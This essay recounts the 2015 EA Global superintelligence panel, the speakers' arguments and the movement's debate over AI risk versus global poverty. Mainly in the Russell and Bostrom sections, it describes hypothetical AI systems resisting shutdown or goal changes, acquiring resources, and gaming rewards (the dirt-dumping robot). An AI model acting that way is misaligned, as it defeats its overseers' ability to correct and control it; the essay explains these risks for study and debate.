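# The superintelligence panel at EA Global 2015, with Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares

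## Who was on the panel, and how did AI risk reach an effective altruism conference?

On 1 August 2015, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares spoke on a panel in Mountain View, California, about what could happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, moderated. The panel was part of Effective Altruism Global (EA Global), a conference held at Google's Quad Campus from 31 July to 2 August, and it set off a dispute about how much of the effective altruism movement's attention AI deserved. Jeff Kaufman, who also spoke at the conference, marked the panel's recording as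 missing in his list *EA Global Videos* (2015), so any account of what the four said has to come from people who were in the room.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that a charity could cure one person of blindness for about £24, and that a professor who went on living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a lifetime. In 2009 he helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" came two years later, from a vote on what to call an umbrella charity.

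Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a problem to which they direct money and careers, such as global poverty or animal welfare. AI became one through an argument about how many people could live in the future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if humanity survives and spreads to other stars, the number could be astronomical. He concluded that anyone who wants to do the most good should work above all on lowering existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. For example, if the future could hold 100 billion lives, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected gain of 100,000 lives. The expected gain rises in proportion to the number of future lives assumed.

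That argument is not specific to AI, but AI is a candidate for the risk most worth working on. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain, and AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. If someone built a superintelligence without solving alignment, people might have no way to correct the mistake.

EA Global was a new name for the Effective Altruism Summit, first organised in 2013 by Leverage Research, a research institute with close ties to the movement. *Save the date for EA Global in August* announced the new name and an expansion to three events: the one at Google, one in Melbourne from 14 to 16 August and one in Oxford from 28 to 30 August. Each had only a few hundred places, while the organisers estimated that the movement had several thousand people. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the umbrella charity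 from the 2011 vote, began running the series in 2015.

### The speakers and the moderator

Bostrom was the founder and director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He was on the panel mostly because of his book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press had published in 2014 and Musk had publicly recommended. He also gave his own talk that weekend, titled "Astronomical Stakes".

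Russell had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig of Google. It was the field's standard textbook and by then existed in 13 languages. Skeptics of AI risk had often pointed out that hardly anyone who built AI seemed worried about it, and Russell was the most prominent exception. He also had a stake in the issue. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, described him as a board member and grant recipient of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.

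Soares had recently become executive director of MIRI. The participant list for the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference, *The Future of AI*, still described him as a research fellow and Luke Muehlhauser as executive director, but by the start of July Krakovna was calling Soares the executive director. He had previously worked at Google. At MIRI he studied how to design agents whose goals match human interests, including "corrigibility", the problem of building a system that lets people correct it.

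Musk was the main attraction. HuffPost's preview of the conference, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* (2015), noted that he regarded advanced AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat" and had given $10 million in January for research on making AI beneficial. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, also gave a reason for having Musk that had little to do with AI. He called Musk "almost the perfect effective altruist" because, as a student, Musk had asked what the world needed, while others ask what they are passionate about. Google's headquarters was an awkward venue because Musk had told his biographer he feared that Larry Page, Google's chief executive and a friend, "could produce something evil by accident".

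Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at FHI, where he was a colleague of Bostrom's, and had also worked at Google. He shared the concerns of all four panellists. A month earlier, on 30 June, Russell and Soares had appeared on a panel titled "Are Superintelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?" at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, with two other AI researchers, Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and the foundation's president. At EA Global, nobody was on stage to argue that the worry was mistaken, so the speakers took the threat more or less as given and discussed how large it was and what to do about it.

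### From GiveWell's doubts to a shared platform

Five years earlier, that line-up would have looked odd to many people who now call themselves effective altruists. The best-documented case is Holden Karnofsky, who founded the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. That same year he heard about AI risk from admirers of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could absorb more money. The institute worked on the theory of machines nobody had built, so it could not meet those criteria. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky called the risks and upsides of AI "enormous" and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

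Karnofsky pressed the point in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to the institute. In their published exchange (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a powerful AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Tallinn granted that nobody could yet put an exact value on such tools, because nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

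In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) set out the full case against the institute in a long review on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of its supporters gathered. The institute hoped to work out mathematically how to give an AI goals in harmony with human ones. In one of three objections to its theory, Karnofsky argued that releasing an all-powerful machine based on such a theory would have a more than 90% chance of going wrong, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the argument, because no one could have tested it first.

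Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute was ignoring a safer design, in which AI works as a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool: it scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would calculate the best action by the same method and then carry it out. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked as a tool and that very advanced AI could too. His third objection was that the whole scenario depended on a sudden jump to superhuman AI. If progress came in smaller steps, lesser tools might transform the world first and make existing theories useless.

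He was equally critical of the organisation. It lacked endorsements from people with relevant expertise, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. He also rejected an argument he often heard from supporters, that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He classed this as a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny probability of a vast benefit outweighs every ordinary consideration, and noted that the institute's leaders also rejected it.

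Muehlhauser, who read a draft of the review, generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky objected to one institute and its reasoning, but he ended the review by calling the reduction of extinction risks a "relatively high-potential cause".

The two sides soon shared a programme at the 2013 Summit, where the keynote speakers were Karnofsky, Tallinn, the philosopher Peter Singer and the investor Peter Thiel. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke there on 2 July about the basic drives he expected intelligent machines to have and about ways of "promoting the good and preventing the bad", according to the abstract of Omohundro (2013), *Effective Altruism Summit Talk*. Karnofsky had criticised an earlier paper of Omohundro's in the review for writing goals into the definition of AI. When Karnofsky met MIRI's Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser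 in January 2014, Yudkowsky told him that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk came from the Summit, according to the transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*.

The subject already had a large following among ordinary members of the movement a year before Musk spoke. Of the 813 people who identified as effective altruists in a 2014 survey, 71 per cent supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk or existential risk. Respondents could choose several causes, so the second figure does not measure how many put AI first. According to the EA Forum history, MIRI came fourth among charities in the same survey, behind three that GiveWell recommended for their work on poverty and health.

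### The book and the Puerto Rico conference

Karnofsky later explained his change of view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), published by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts stayed silent because they had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he began to suspect that most had not thought about the issue or feared looking unserious.

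Karnofsky found the message of *Superintelligence* close to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, and he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, it won praise, Russell publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and Karnofsky saw no researcher make the tool-and-agent argument he had thought so strong. The growing excitement about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

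The other event he singled out was the meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, for which FLI had drawn up the participant list. The organisers barred journalists and forbade anyone to share a speaker's statements without permission. The scientific committee included Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which made it hard to dismiss the participants as outsiders. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Russell spoke on the first full day about the long-term future of AI. On the second, Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman.

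Soares and Dewey attended too. All five people who would share the stage in August are listed in both the participant list and the caption to the group photograph. At least seven others from that meeting also spoke at EA Global, including Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the psychologist Joshua Greene. Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for GiveWell, was at the meeting as well.

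An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI beneficial. Its wording was broad, so Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He was persuaded by reports that the strong counterarguments he had expected did not come up at the meeting, and by early 2015 he considered the alignment problem a real risk. Writing for FLI, Conn (2015) claimed more broadly in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year, and that this "all changed quickly". FLI had organised the conference and had reason to think well of its effects. Karnofsky had no such stake, but he was a single grantmaker, and his evidence was largely that researchers had no good reply, which is weaker than evidence that they agreed.

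### How much of the programme concerned AI

Kaufman's index of EA Global lists 31 sessions, including those whose recordings he could not find. Based on their titles and speakers, they fall roughly into the following groups.

| Subject | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The movement: its organisations, careers, local groups and growth | 13 |
| AI (the superintelligence panel) | 1 |
| Existential risk and the far future in general | 2 |
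| Global poverty | 1 |
| Animal advocacy | 1 |
| Policy change | 1 |
| Other: philanthropy, rationality, media, entrepreneurship, biology and so on | 12 |

By this count, effective altruists spent far more time on effective altruism than on AI. The poverty session had three speakers, including Michael Faye of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people. The animal advocacy session also had three, and the policy session had two. Sixteen organisations reported on their work in two further sessions, and three of them (MIRI, FLI and FHI) worked on AI risk.

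The count still understates AI's presence, because it gives Musk's panel the same weight as a session on running a local chapter and ignores attendance. Soares also appeared on a panel about existential risk, and Bostrom gave a solo talk arguing for caring about the far future, an argument on which much of the concern with AI depends. The advance publicity also gave AI more prominence. HuffPost led with Musk and left farm animals, cash transfers and criminal justice reform to a list of "other hot topics" near the end. Someone who followed the conference through its headlines could easily have taken it for an AI event, and some attendees complained that AI had dominated it.

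Dewey had announced the panel as a conversation about effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI, and had asked effective altruists to send him questions. Several of the questions were practical, including one about whether someone with technical skills should become a safety researcher or take a well-paid job and donate to MIRI or FLI. Another person cited Karnofsky's 2012 review, said the movement's charity evaluators still hesitated to recommend AI safety, and asked what the panellists were doing to change that. Karnofsky, who was also speaking at the conference, had largely changed his mind by then.

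## What did the four speakers argue?

A recording of the panel has apparently never surfaced. On 28 August 2015, the organisers posted more than 40 conference videos to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. These included EA Global's *Hilary Greaves, Peter Singer, David Pearce, & Justin Oakley* (2015) and Bostrom's solo talk, but the superintelligence panel does not appear among them. A forum user called Xerxes asked for it in September and again in October. In November, Kaufman's *EA Global Videos* lacked the panel and eight other videos, including a session on existential risk with Soares, and two rounds of updates in 2016 did not add the panel. With so many videos missing, the organisers more likely failed to record or upload the session than chose to withhold it.

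No transcript or attendee's notes seem to be online either. The surviving record consists of press reports, a few remarks that audience members later repeated, and a photograph of the five men on stage, which appeared later that month in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism*. The main press reports are by Tess Townsend in Inc. and Melody Guan in HuffPost, both from 3 August. The surviving quotations are short, so the reasoning behind them has to come mostly from what the speakers wrote and said elsewhere around that time.

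### Musk on preparing for AI

Townsend's headline was "Elon Musk: AI Is Going to Happen. Let's Prepare For It". It presents Musk as certain that advanced AI will arrive and asking what people should do beforehand.

Musk had already said publicly why he was worried. On 2 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book in a tweet and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The New York Times's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). That October, when someone at an MIT symposium asked whether he planned to enter the field himself, he compared AI research to "summoning the demon" (The Daily Dot, *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*).

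Two months after the panel, Musk and the investor Steve Jurvetson discussed which fields would advance most in the next 20 years, in a conversation that Stanford eCorner published as *Looking Into the Future* (2015). AI was one of them, and their first example was the self-driving car. Musk said it would take longer for cars to drive themselves anywhere than on highways, where Tesla was already testing self-driving with customers and hoped to release it within weeks.

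The same distinction is a reason to doubt his confidence about AI in general. Software that steers a car along a highway does one job under restricted conditions. In 2015 it was good evidence that AI was improving, but not that anyone would soon build a machine that outperformed humans in nearly every domain.

Saying that AI is "going to happen" also leaves out the choice of whether to build it. Before the panel, one effective altruist submitted a question to Dewey asking why there wasn't more discussion of how to regulate, delay or stop the development of AI. Another expected the American and Chinese governments to become heavily involved because of AI's military value, and asked whether it was time for official international coordination. Dewey had warned that he might not get to every question, and it is not known which ones he asked. The usual case against stopping is that many companies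 and countries could build AI, so a ban that binds only some of them would give the lead to the others. That would make stopping very difficult, but it doesn't mean that AI will come whatever anyone does.

### Russell on machines with the wrong objective

Guan quoted Russell as saying that AI research should be about "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race". In an essay that year for Edge, a website that publishes scientists and other thinkers, Russell criticized how his field defined success.

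AI researchers normally give a machine a utility function, which is a score for how good each possible outcome is. They then try to build a machine that gets the highest score it can expect. In symbols, the machine picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the machine does *a*, and U(*s*) is the outcome's score. Most AI research improves the machine's estimates of P or its search for the best *a*. Neither does anything for U, which comes from the designer. A machine can therefore become much better at pursuing its objective while its behaviour gets worse.

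Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dirt it picks up. A simple robot cleans the floor, but a cleverer one may discover that it earns more by emptying its bag onto the carpet and picking up the same dirt again. Russell used the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which converts all the matter it can reach into them. He thought such a machine could cause human extinction if it were more capable than humans.

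Russell's machine does harm without malice, because it competently pursues a goal that somebody specified badly. By contrast, ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the announcement for the June debate in which Russell and Soares took part, connected public fears of AI with the "digital supervillains" in that year's films.

He gave no date for any of this. He answered people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries by pointing out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but it is hardly evidence that they are wrong about AI.

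Russell proposed that machines learn U from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone's behaviour, assumes the person has a goal, and works out which goal would explain the behaviour. A robot whose owner makes coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee in the morning, but it doesn't start to want coffee itself. Ryan Carey's forum post *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) mentioned a recent talk in which Russell had called for more work of this kind and less fine-tuning of deep neural networks, but Carey did not say whether the talk was the panel.

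Russell was fairly optimistic about the method. People have written and filmed an enormous amount about what they do and what they think of each other's actions, and machines could share what they learned from it. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, because household robots and self-driving cars also need to understand what people value. He saw no reason learning human values should be harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He also thought a machine could start out very uncertain about those values and averse to risk, so that it would consult people at length before doing anything drastic.

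Inferring values from behaviour is the most doubtful step. Russell admitted that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. Someone who smokes every day while trying to give up may behave much like someone who is happy to smoke, and a machine that assumes people are good at pursuing their goals will confuse the two. Russell also said that researchers did not yet know how much more harm small errors in alignment would do as machines became more capable. If the harm increases steeply, a method that is good enough for a household robot could be disastrous in a superintelligence.

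His comparison with learning about the rest of the world has a further complication. A very capable paper-clip machine might understand human values perfectly well and still make paper clips, because its utility function gives those values no weight. Learning human values is enough only if the designer has already made the machine give them weight.

### Bostrom on goals and the far future

Bostrom gave people in the audience a "low" probability of making a difference on AI risk, and this remark caused the most argument afterwards. His argument in *Superintelligence* that AI is dangerous begins with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so a machine could be brilliant at chemistry, finance and persuasion and use all of it to make paper clips. It would not count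 this as a mistake, because it would rate its plans by how many paper clips they produced.

Bostrom then argues in the book that machines with very different final goals would have many of the same intermediate ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible can't prove any after its owners switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them from doing so, even though it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to acquire computers, electricity and money, because more computing power would let it prove more theorems. And it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would prove fewer theorems if it had a different one. The same reasoning applies to making paper clips and to most other goals.

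The strength of these reasons depends on the machine's goal and design. A machine that only has to book one flight seems to have little use for a power station. Bostrom argued in the book that even a limited goal can go wrong, because a machine told to make exactly a million paper clips could never be completely certain that it had done so and might keep using resources to check. This is true of a machine that maximises the probability of success, but not necessarily of one that stops when it is 99% sure. The orthogonality thesis has a similar gap, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce a dangerous one.

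Bostrom's keynote that weekend was about what a catastrophe would destroy. EA Global's *Nick Bostrom* (2015) describes it as a talk on the opportunity costs of delayed technological development. Bostrom made the underlying argument in *Astronomical Waste*, where he starts from the number of people who could live in the future and argues that each year of delay in using the resources of the reachable universe wastes lives that could have been worth living. He concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

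If humanity could use those resources for a billion years, and each year were equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. On these assumptions, almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely.

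The fullest summary of Bostrom's talk, *Astronomical stakes* (2015), is an AI-generated abstract, so its details may be unreliable. According to the abstract, Bostrom answered an objection from infinite ethics (if the universe already contains infinite value, adding to it seems to change nothing) and another from the possibility that humans live in a simulation. He also suggested that handing out bed nets could do a lot to reduce existential risk. If he did say that, he was suggesting that fighting poverty could also help protect the far future, whereas many people at the conference treated the two as competing causes.

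The calculation assumes that lowering a risk now will still make a difference in a billion years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney later questioned this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, arguing that the stakes grow as one looks further ahead, but the effects of present actions also get harder to predict. For example, if there is a 0.1% chance every year that some other event cancels the gain, the gain lasts 1,000 years on average. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth ten years of delay instead of ten million. Bostrom could reply that the yearly chance should fall over time, because a civilisation spread across many stars would be very hard to destroy, but it would have to fall a long way for the calculation to hold.

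### Soares on the case for alignment research

Soares's remarks on stage are harder to recover than his views. Shortly before the conference, in a July post called "Four Background Claims", he had listed the beliefs behind MIRI's work:

1. Humans have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals in many different domains.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
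3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future.
4. Highly intelligent AI systems will not be beneficial by default.

The first claim makes it reasonable to speak of "general" intelligence rather than a collection of separate skills. The third relies on the example of humans, who control the fate of stronger and faster animals because they are better at planning and inventing. The fourth is similar to Bostrom's argument about goals. A machine doesn't come to share human values just by getting smarter, so somebody has to give it the right ones.

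At the end of August, MIRI made the bolder claim that a catastrophe from misaligned AI was highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it. The institute expected AI to outperform humans eventually, possibly within a few decades and quite plausibly within the century. But it thought disaster might not be likely if the field made alignment one of its main concerns, which is why it considered the work so valuable. If research cut the probability of catastrophe from, say, 50% to 40%, the benefit would be huge even for someone who cared only about people alive today. Research would achieve little if disaster were certain or nearly impossible.

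But MIRI gave no figure for "high", and one can't be derived from the four claims. Even if a machine won't be beneficial automatically, its makers might fix that in the ordinary course of business, as they fix other faults. Russell expected them to have solid economic reasons to try. So it is probably wrong to judge an institute like MIRI against a world in which nobody does anything. Its value depends on which problems companies would leave unsolved, most likely those that do no commercial damage until a system is powerful enough to resist correction.

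The speed of progress also matters, because gradual progress would give developers more chances to learn from weaker systems. One person who sent in questions doubted that human-level AI would lead to a sudden leap. The world's AI researchers had not produced extremely fast progress, so the questioner saw no reason to expect it from an AI that was only as smart as they were. But software can run in many copies and on faster hardware, so an AI that matched the research community one year might do many times as much research the next, unless a shortage of computing power or slow experiments held it up. The questioner also wondered whether progress would come from a few large insights or many small ones, and thought that evidence of a single learning algorithm in the human brain would suggest at least one large insight was still to come.

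The same person asked about slowing the development of computer chips to make the transition more gradual. Musk, for instance, could hire semiconductor researchers to work on batteries or rockets instead. The questioner conceded that this would only work for a while, because wages would rise and attract more students to the field.

### Where they differed

The four agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but their arguments relied on different premises. Russell's case for alignment research would hold even if superintelligence were centuries away, because he thought self-driving cars and household robots already justified it. Bostrom's keynote depended on the enormous value of the far future. MIRI's case depended mainly on the probability of an AI disaster, so someone who thought one very unlikely would have little reason to accept it. Musk's public warnings were more dramatic than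 any of these and contained much less argument.

They also had different ideas about what research to do. Russell wanted mainstream AI to change its goal, and the research method he had in mind grew out of existing techniques. MIRI was trying to develop formal tools for aligning smarter-than-human systems, and described itself as the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on the problem. Bostrom wanted research on strategy as well, if the abstract of his keynote is right. These approaches could complement each other, but a donor or a student still had to choose between them.

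The person who had asked Dewey whether to donate or become a researcher also asked whether money or researchers were scarcer, given Musk's gift and MIRI's plans to hire several more people if its fundraising went well. In reply, someone on the forum suggested applying for a job at MIRI and saying how much you would donate if it turned you down, so that MIRI could decide whether it needed the researcher or the money more. Someone else proposed a course on AI safety for the hundreds of universities that used Russell's textbook. Another person asked what careers were open to people not suited to mathematics or decision theory, and how to get started in one.

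## How did the press and effective altruists respond?

In July 2015, Nico Pitney wrote a friendly preview of the conference for HuffPost, describing it as a gathering of "nerd altruists". He explained why they preferred mosquito nets to microloans, and introduced Matt Wage, a trader who had given away about half of his pre-tax income in his first year on Wall Street. Pitney also described catastrophic risks as unlikely events that could devastate civilisation, and quoted Alterman's belief that Google had more effective altruists than any other company. Critics raised both points in August.

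On 10 August, a week after Townsend's and Guan's reports on the panel, Vox published Dylan Matthews's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews liked the movement, and praised GiveWell for pushing donors towards evidence and effective altruists for taking factory farming seriously. But he found the movement "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and thought its growing interest in AI had more to do with who its members were than with helping people.

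The charity press quickly covered his article. On 11 August, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised it and repeated his description of the AI panel as the "most hyped event" of the weekend. A day later, Philanthropy Daily (2015) reported one of his calculations and added that effective altruists did care a great deal about poverty. Neither item described the panellists' arguments.

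### Was AI crowding out global poverty?

Matthews wrote that effective altruism had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty and was turning into a way of funding computer science research. Several people at the conference told him that, compared with preventing an AI catastrophe, global poverty was a "rounding error".

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They said that people focused on AI were a minority, and listed four organisations that worked mainly on the developing world, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can. They also pointed out that the panel came just after a featured talk by Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. The reply fairly corrects the idea that the organisers had forgotten poverty, but it gives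 little evidence of what people discussed between sessions. Matthews later recalled that most of his conversations there were about AI risk.

Hutchinson and her colleague called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor. They added that reducing poverty matters even to someone who cares mostly about the distant future, because healthier people get more education and become more productive, which strengthens their economies and makes conflict less likely. This argument shows that fighting poverty has lasting benefits, but not that they are anywhere near as large as those of preventing extinction, so it probably would not have persuaded the people who used the phrase "rounding error".

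Kaufman made a different argument on 16 August, in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015). He thought the advocates of AI safety were wrong, though not obviously so. In his view, the disagreement came down to questions on which thoughtful people differ, such as whether it matters morally to bring additional people into existence, and whether researchers can make progress with little feedback on their work. He thought most people who gave to AI safety would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism. A few had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but far more had joined the movement and greatly increased their giving to poverty charities.

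If Kaufman was right, poverty charities were better off with a movement that included AI than with no movement. But he gave no figures, and Matthews was comparing the movement with what it could have been. If talk of AI put off people who would otherwise have given to poverty charities, those charities could still have lost money. Scott Alexander, a doctor who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, defended AI safety against Matthews in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) but agreed that existential risk was not the movement's most useful public face.

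Some effective altruists thought Matthews had identified a real problem. One, who had missed the conference because of visa restrictions, commented under Carey's response that the article was also about how people focused on existential risk treated those focused on poverty. The commenter believed the movement was increasingly marginalising poverty, and that some organisations featured it prominently in their publicity to attract recruits, then steered them towards other causes. The commenter declined to name the organisations, so the accusation cannot be checked.

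Matthews also worried about "meta-charity", giving money or time to expand the movement itself. He thought that, taken too far, this would produce a movement that was very good at growing but not necessarily good at helping anyone. The programme supports this complaint better than his complaint about AI, since more of it was about the movement than about any other subject. Hutchinson and her colleague saw "some truth" in the charge that effective altruists were self-congratulatory, and said their organisation employed someone full-time to make the movement more inclusive.

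### Did AI safety suit the people who promoted it?

According to Matthews, computer scientists had persuaded each other that the way to save the world was to do computer science. Carey replied that critics would dismiss people worried about AI as uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and as self-interested if they were. He also gave three counterexamples. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and switched to making it safe. Bostrom started out as a philosopher, and Russell was already an AI professor when he began to take the risk seriously during a sabbatical.

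These are three prominent people, whereas Matthews was talking about the movement's membership. Another commenter objected that Matthews could have made the same accusation against any cause, because people who work on animal welfare or poverty also promote what they already care about. That is true, and a convenient belief can still be correct. But Matthews's point about the movement's make-up still matters, because agreement among a thousand people with similar jobs and friends is weaker evidence for an argument than the same agreement among people with little in common.

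Matthews also suspected that trying to reduce AI risk might be self-defeating, because he found it hard to think of ways to do it other than more AI research, which could bring the catastrophe closer. Carey answered that some of the work was political or involved forecasting, and that the technical work aimed to make safety advance faster than AI's general abilities.

For example, suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and the methods to control it are 25 years away. A project that brings the methods forward to year 18 and dangerous AI to year 19 is worth doing, even though it speeds up both, because the methods would then come first. One that brings the methods forward to year 22 but dangerous AI to year 15 makes things worse, even if it is called safety research. Carey thought it would be odd if every possible approach raised the risk, and he was probably right. But a donor has to choose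 a particular project, and in 2015 it was hard to tell in advance whether a project would raise or lower the risk.

### The argument from tiny probabilities

When Matthews questioned whether anyone could do much about AI risk, people at the conference usually answered that even a very small chance of success would outweigh the fight against poverty, because so many people could live in the future. He recognised this as Pascal's mugging, the kind of argument that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012. Matthews imagined a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you pay him $10 to cast a spell. You almost certainly don't believe him, but if you multiply even a minuscule chance that he is right by the number of future lives, you should pay. The animal advocate Matt Ball was still quoting the example with approval in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021).

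The number of lives came from Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² lives of 100 years each if people learned to travel between stars and emulate human brains on computers. Bostrom gave the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, but still valued a tiny reduction in existential risk at a hundred billion times a billion lives. Matthews misstated this as 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people would save, understating Bostrom's figure by a factor of roughly a billion. Philanthropy Daily reprinted Matthews's calculation.

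Matthews then considered a $1,000 donation to MIRI. If it cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, the expected number of lives saved would be

10⁵² × 10⁻¹⁷ = 10³⁵

and the donation would be brilliant. If it cut the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, the result would be

10⁵² × 10⁻⁶⁵ = 10⁻¹³

which is a ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to know which figure was closer, and so he saw no basis for preferring MIRI to a poverty charity.

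Pitney's preview had cited one analyst's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $3,340, so $1,000 would save about 0.3 lives. Given Bostrom's number, the same $1,000 does more good at MIRI if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. Matthews's first figure is far above this threshold and his second is far below it.

Alexander thought the second figure was absurd. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, a newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher learns he has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. He said this was ten times more likely than a $1,000 donation averting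 an AI disaster, but he had miscounted the zeroes in Matthews's figure and read it as 10⁻⁶⁶. With the correct count the two are equally likely, so his objection still holds. Alexander advised checking an invented number against something familiar before relying on it.

One of Alexander's readers pointed out that rolling a ten-sided die 68 times and getting the same number each time has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁷. Alexander replied that he hadn't meant such contrived cases. Others said that a donation can prevent a catastrophe only if a long series of specific events occurs. This is a good reason to assign a small probability, but not one as small as Matthews needed. If each event had an independent one-in-ten chance, the series would have to contain more than 50 of them before mosquito nets became the better choice.

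One reader also pointed out that a donation might create new risks, which is a bigger problem for Alexander. The value of a donation depends on the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. If both chances are one in a million, the expected benefit is zero, even without assuming a probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁵. A donor who can't tell which chance is larger doesn't know whether to expect an enormous benefit or loss. Matthews's suspicion that safety research could increase the risk it was meant to reduce was therefore a better argument than his arithmetic.

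Another reader complained that Alexander laughed at the tiny number and accepted the huge one without question. Someone replied that the future population would be enormous even if humanity never left the solar system. Carey thought the case did not need such numbers. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as the present one, and each person in them counts for a tenth as much as someone alive today, those generations together count for 1.2 times as much as everyone now living.

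Carey also argued that Matthews had confused uncertainty with extreme doubt. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence would be enough to give a machine power over people, and whether AI might work as a tool instead of an agent. Carey said that someone unsure about such questions should put the probabilities closer to 50% than to 10⁻⁵⁰. That is reasonable for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't follow for the probability Matthews used in his calculation, which was that a particular $1,000 would prevent one.

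A commenter asked Carey for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Carey called this question "harder" and listed the field's achievements so far, including some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book and meetings with the British and German governments. He admitted that none of these yet showed how to build a friendly AI, but he thought a young and quickly growing field had a reasonable chance of finding out.

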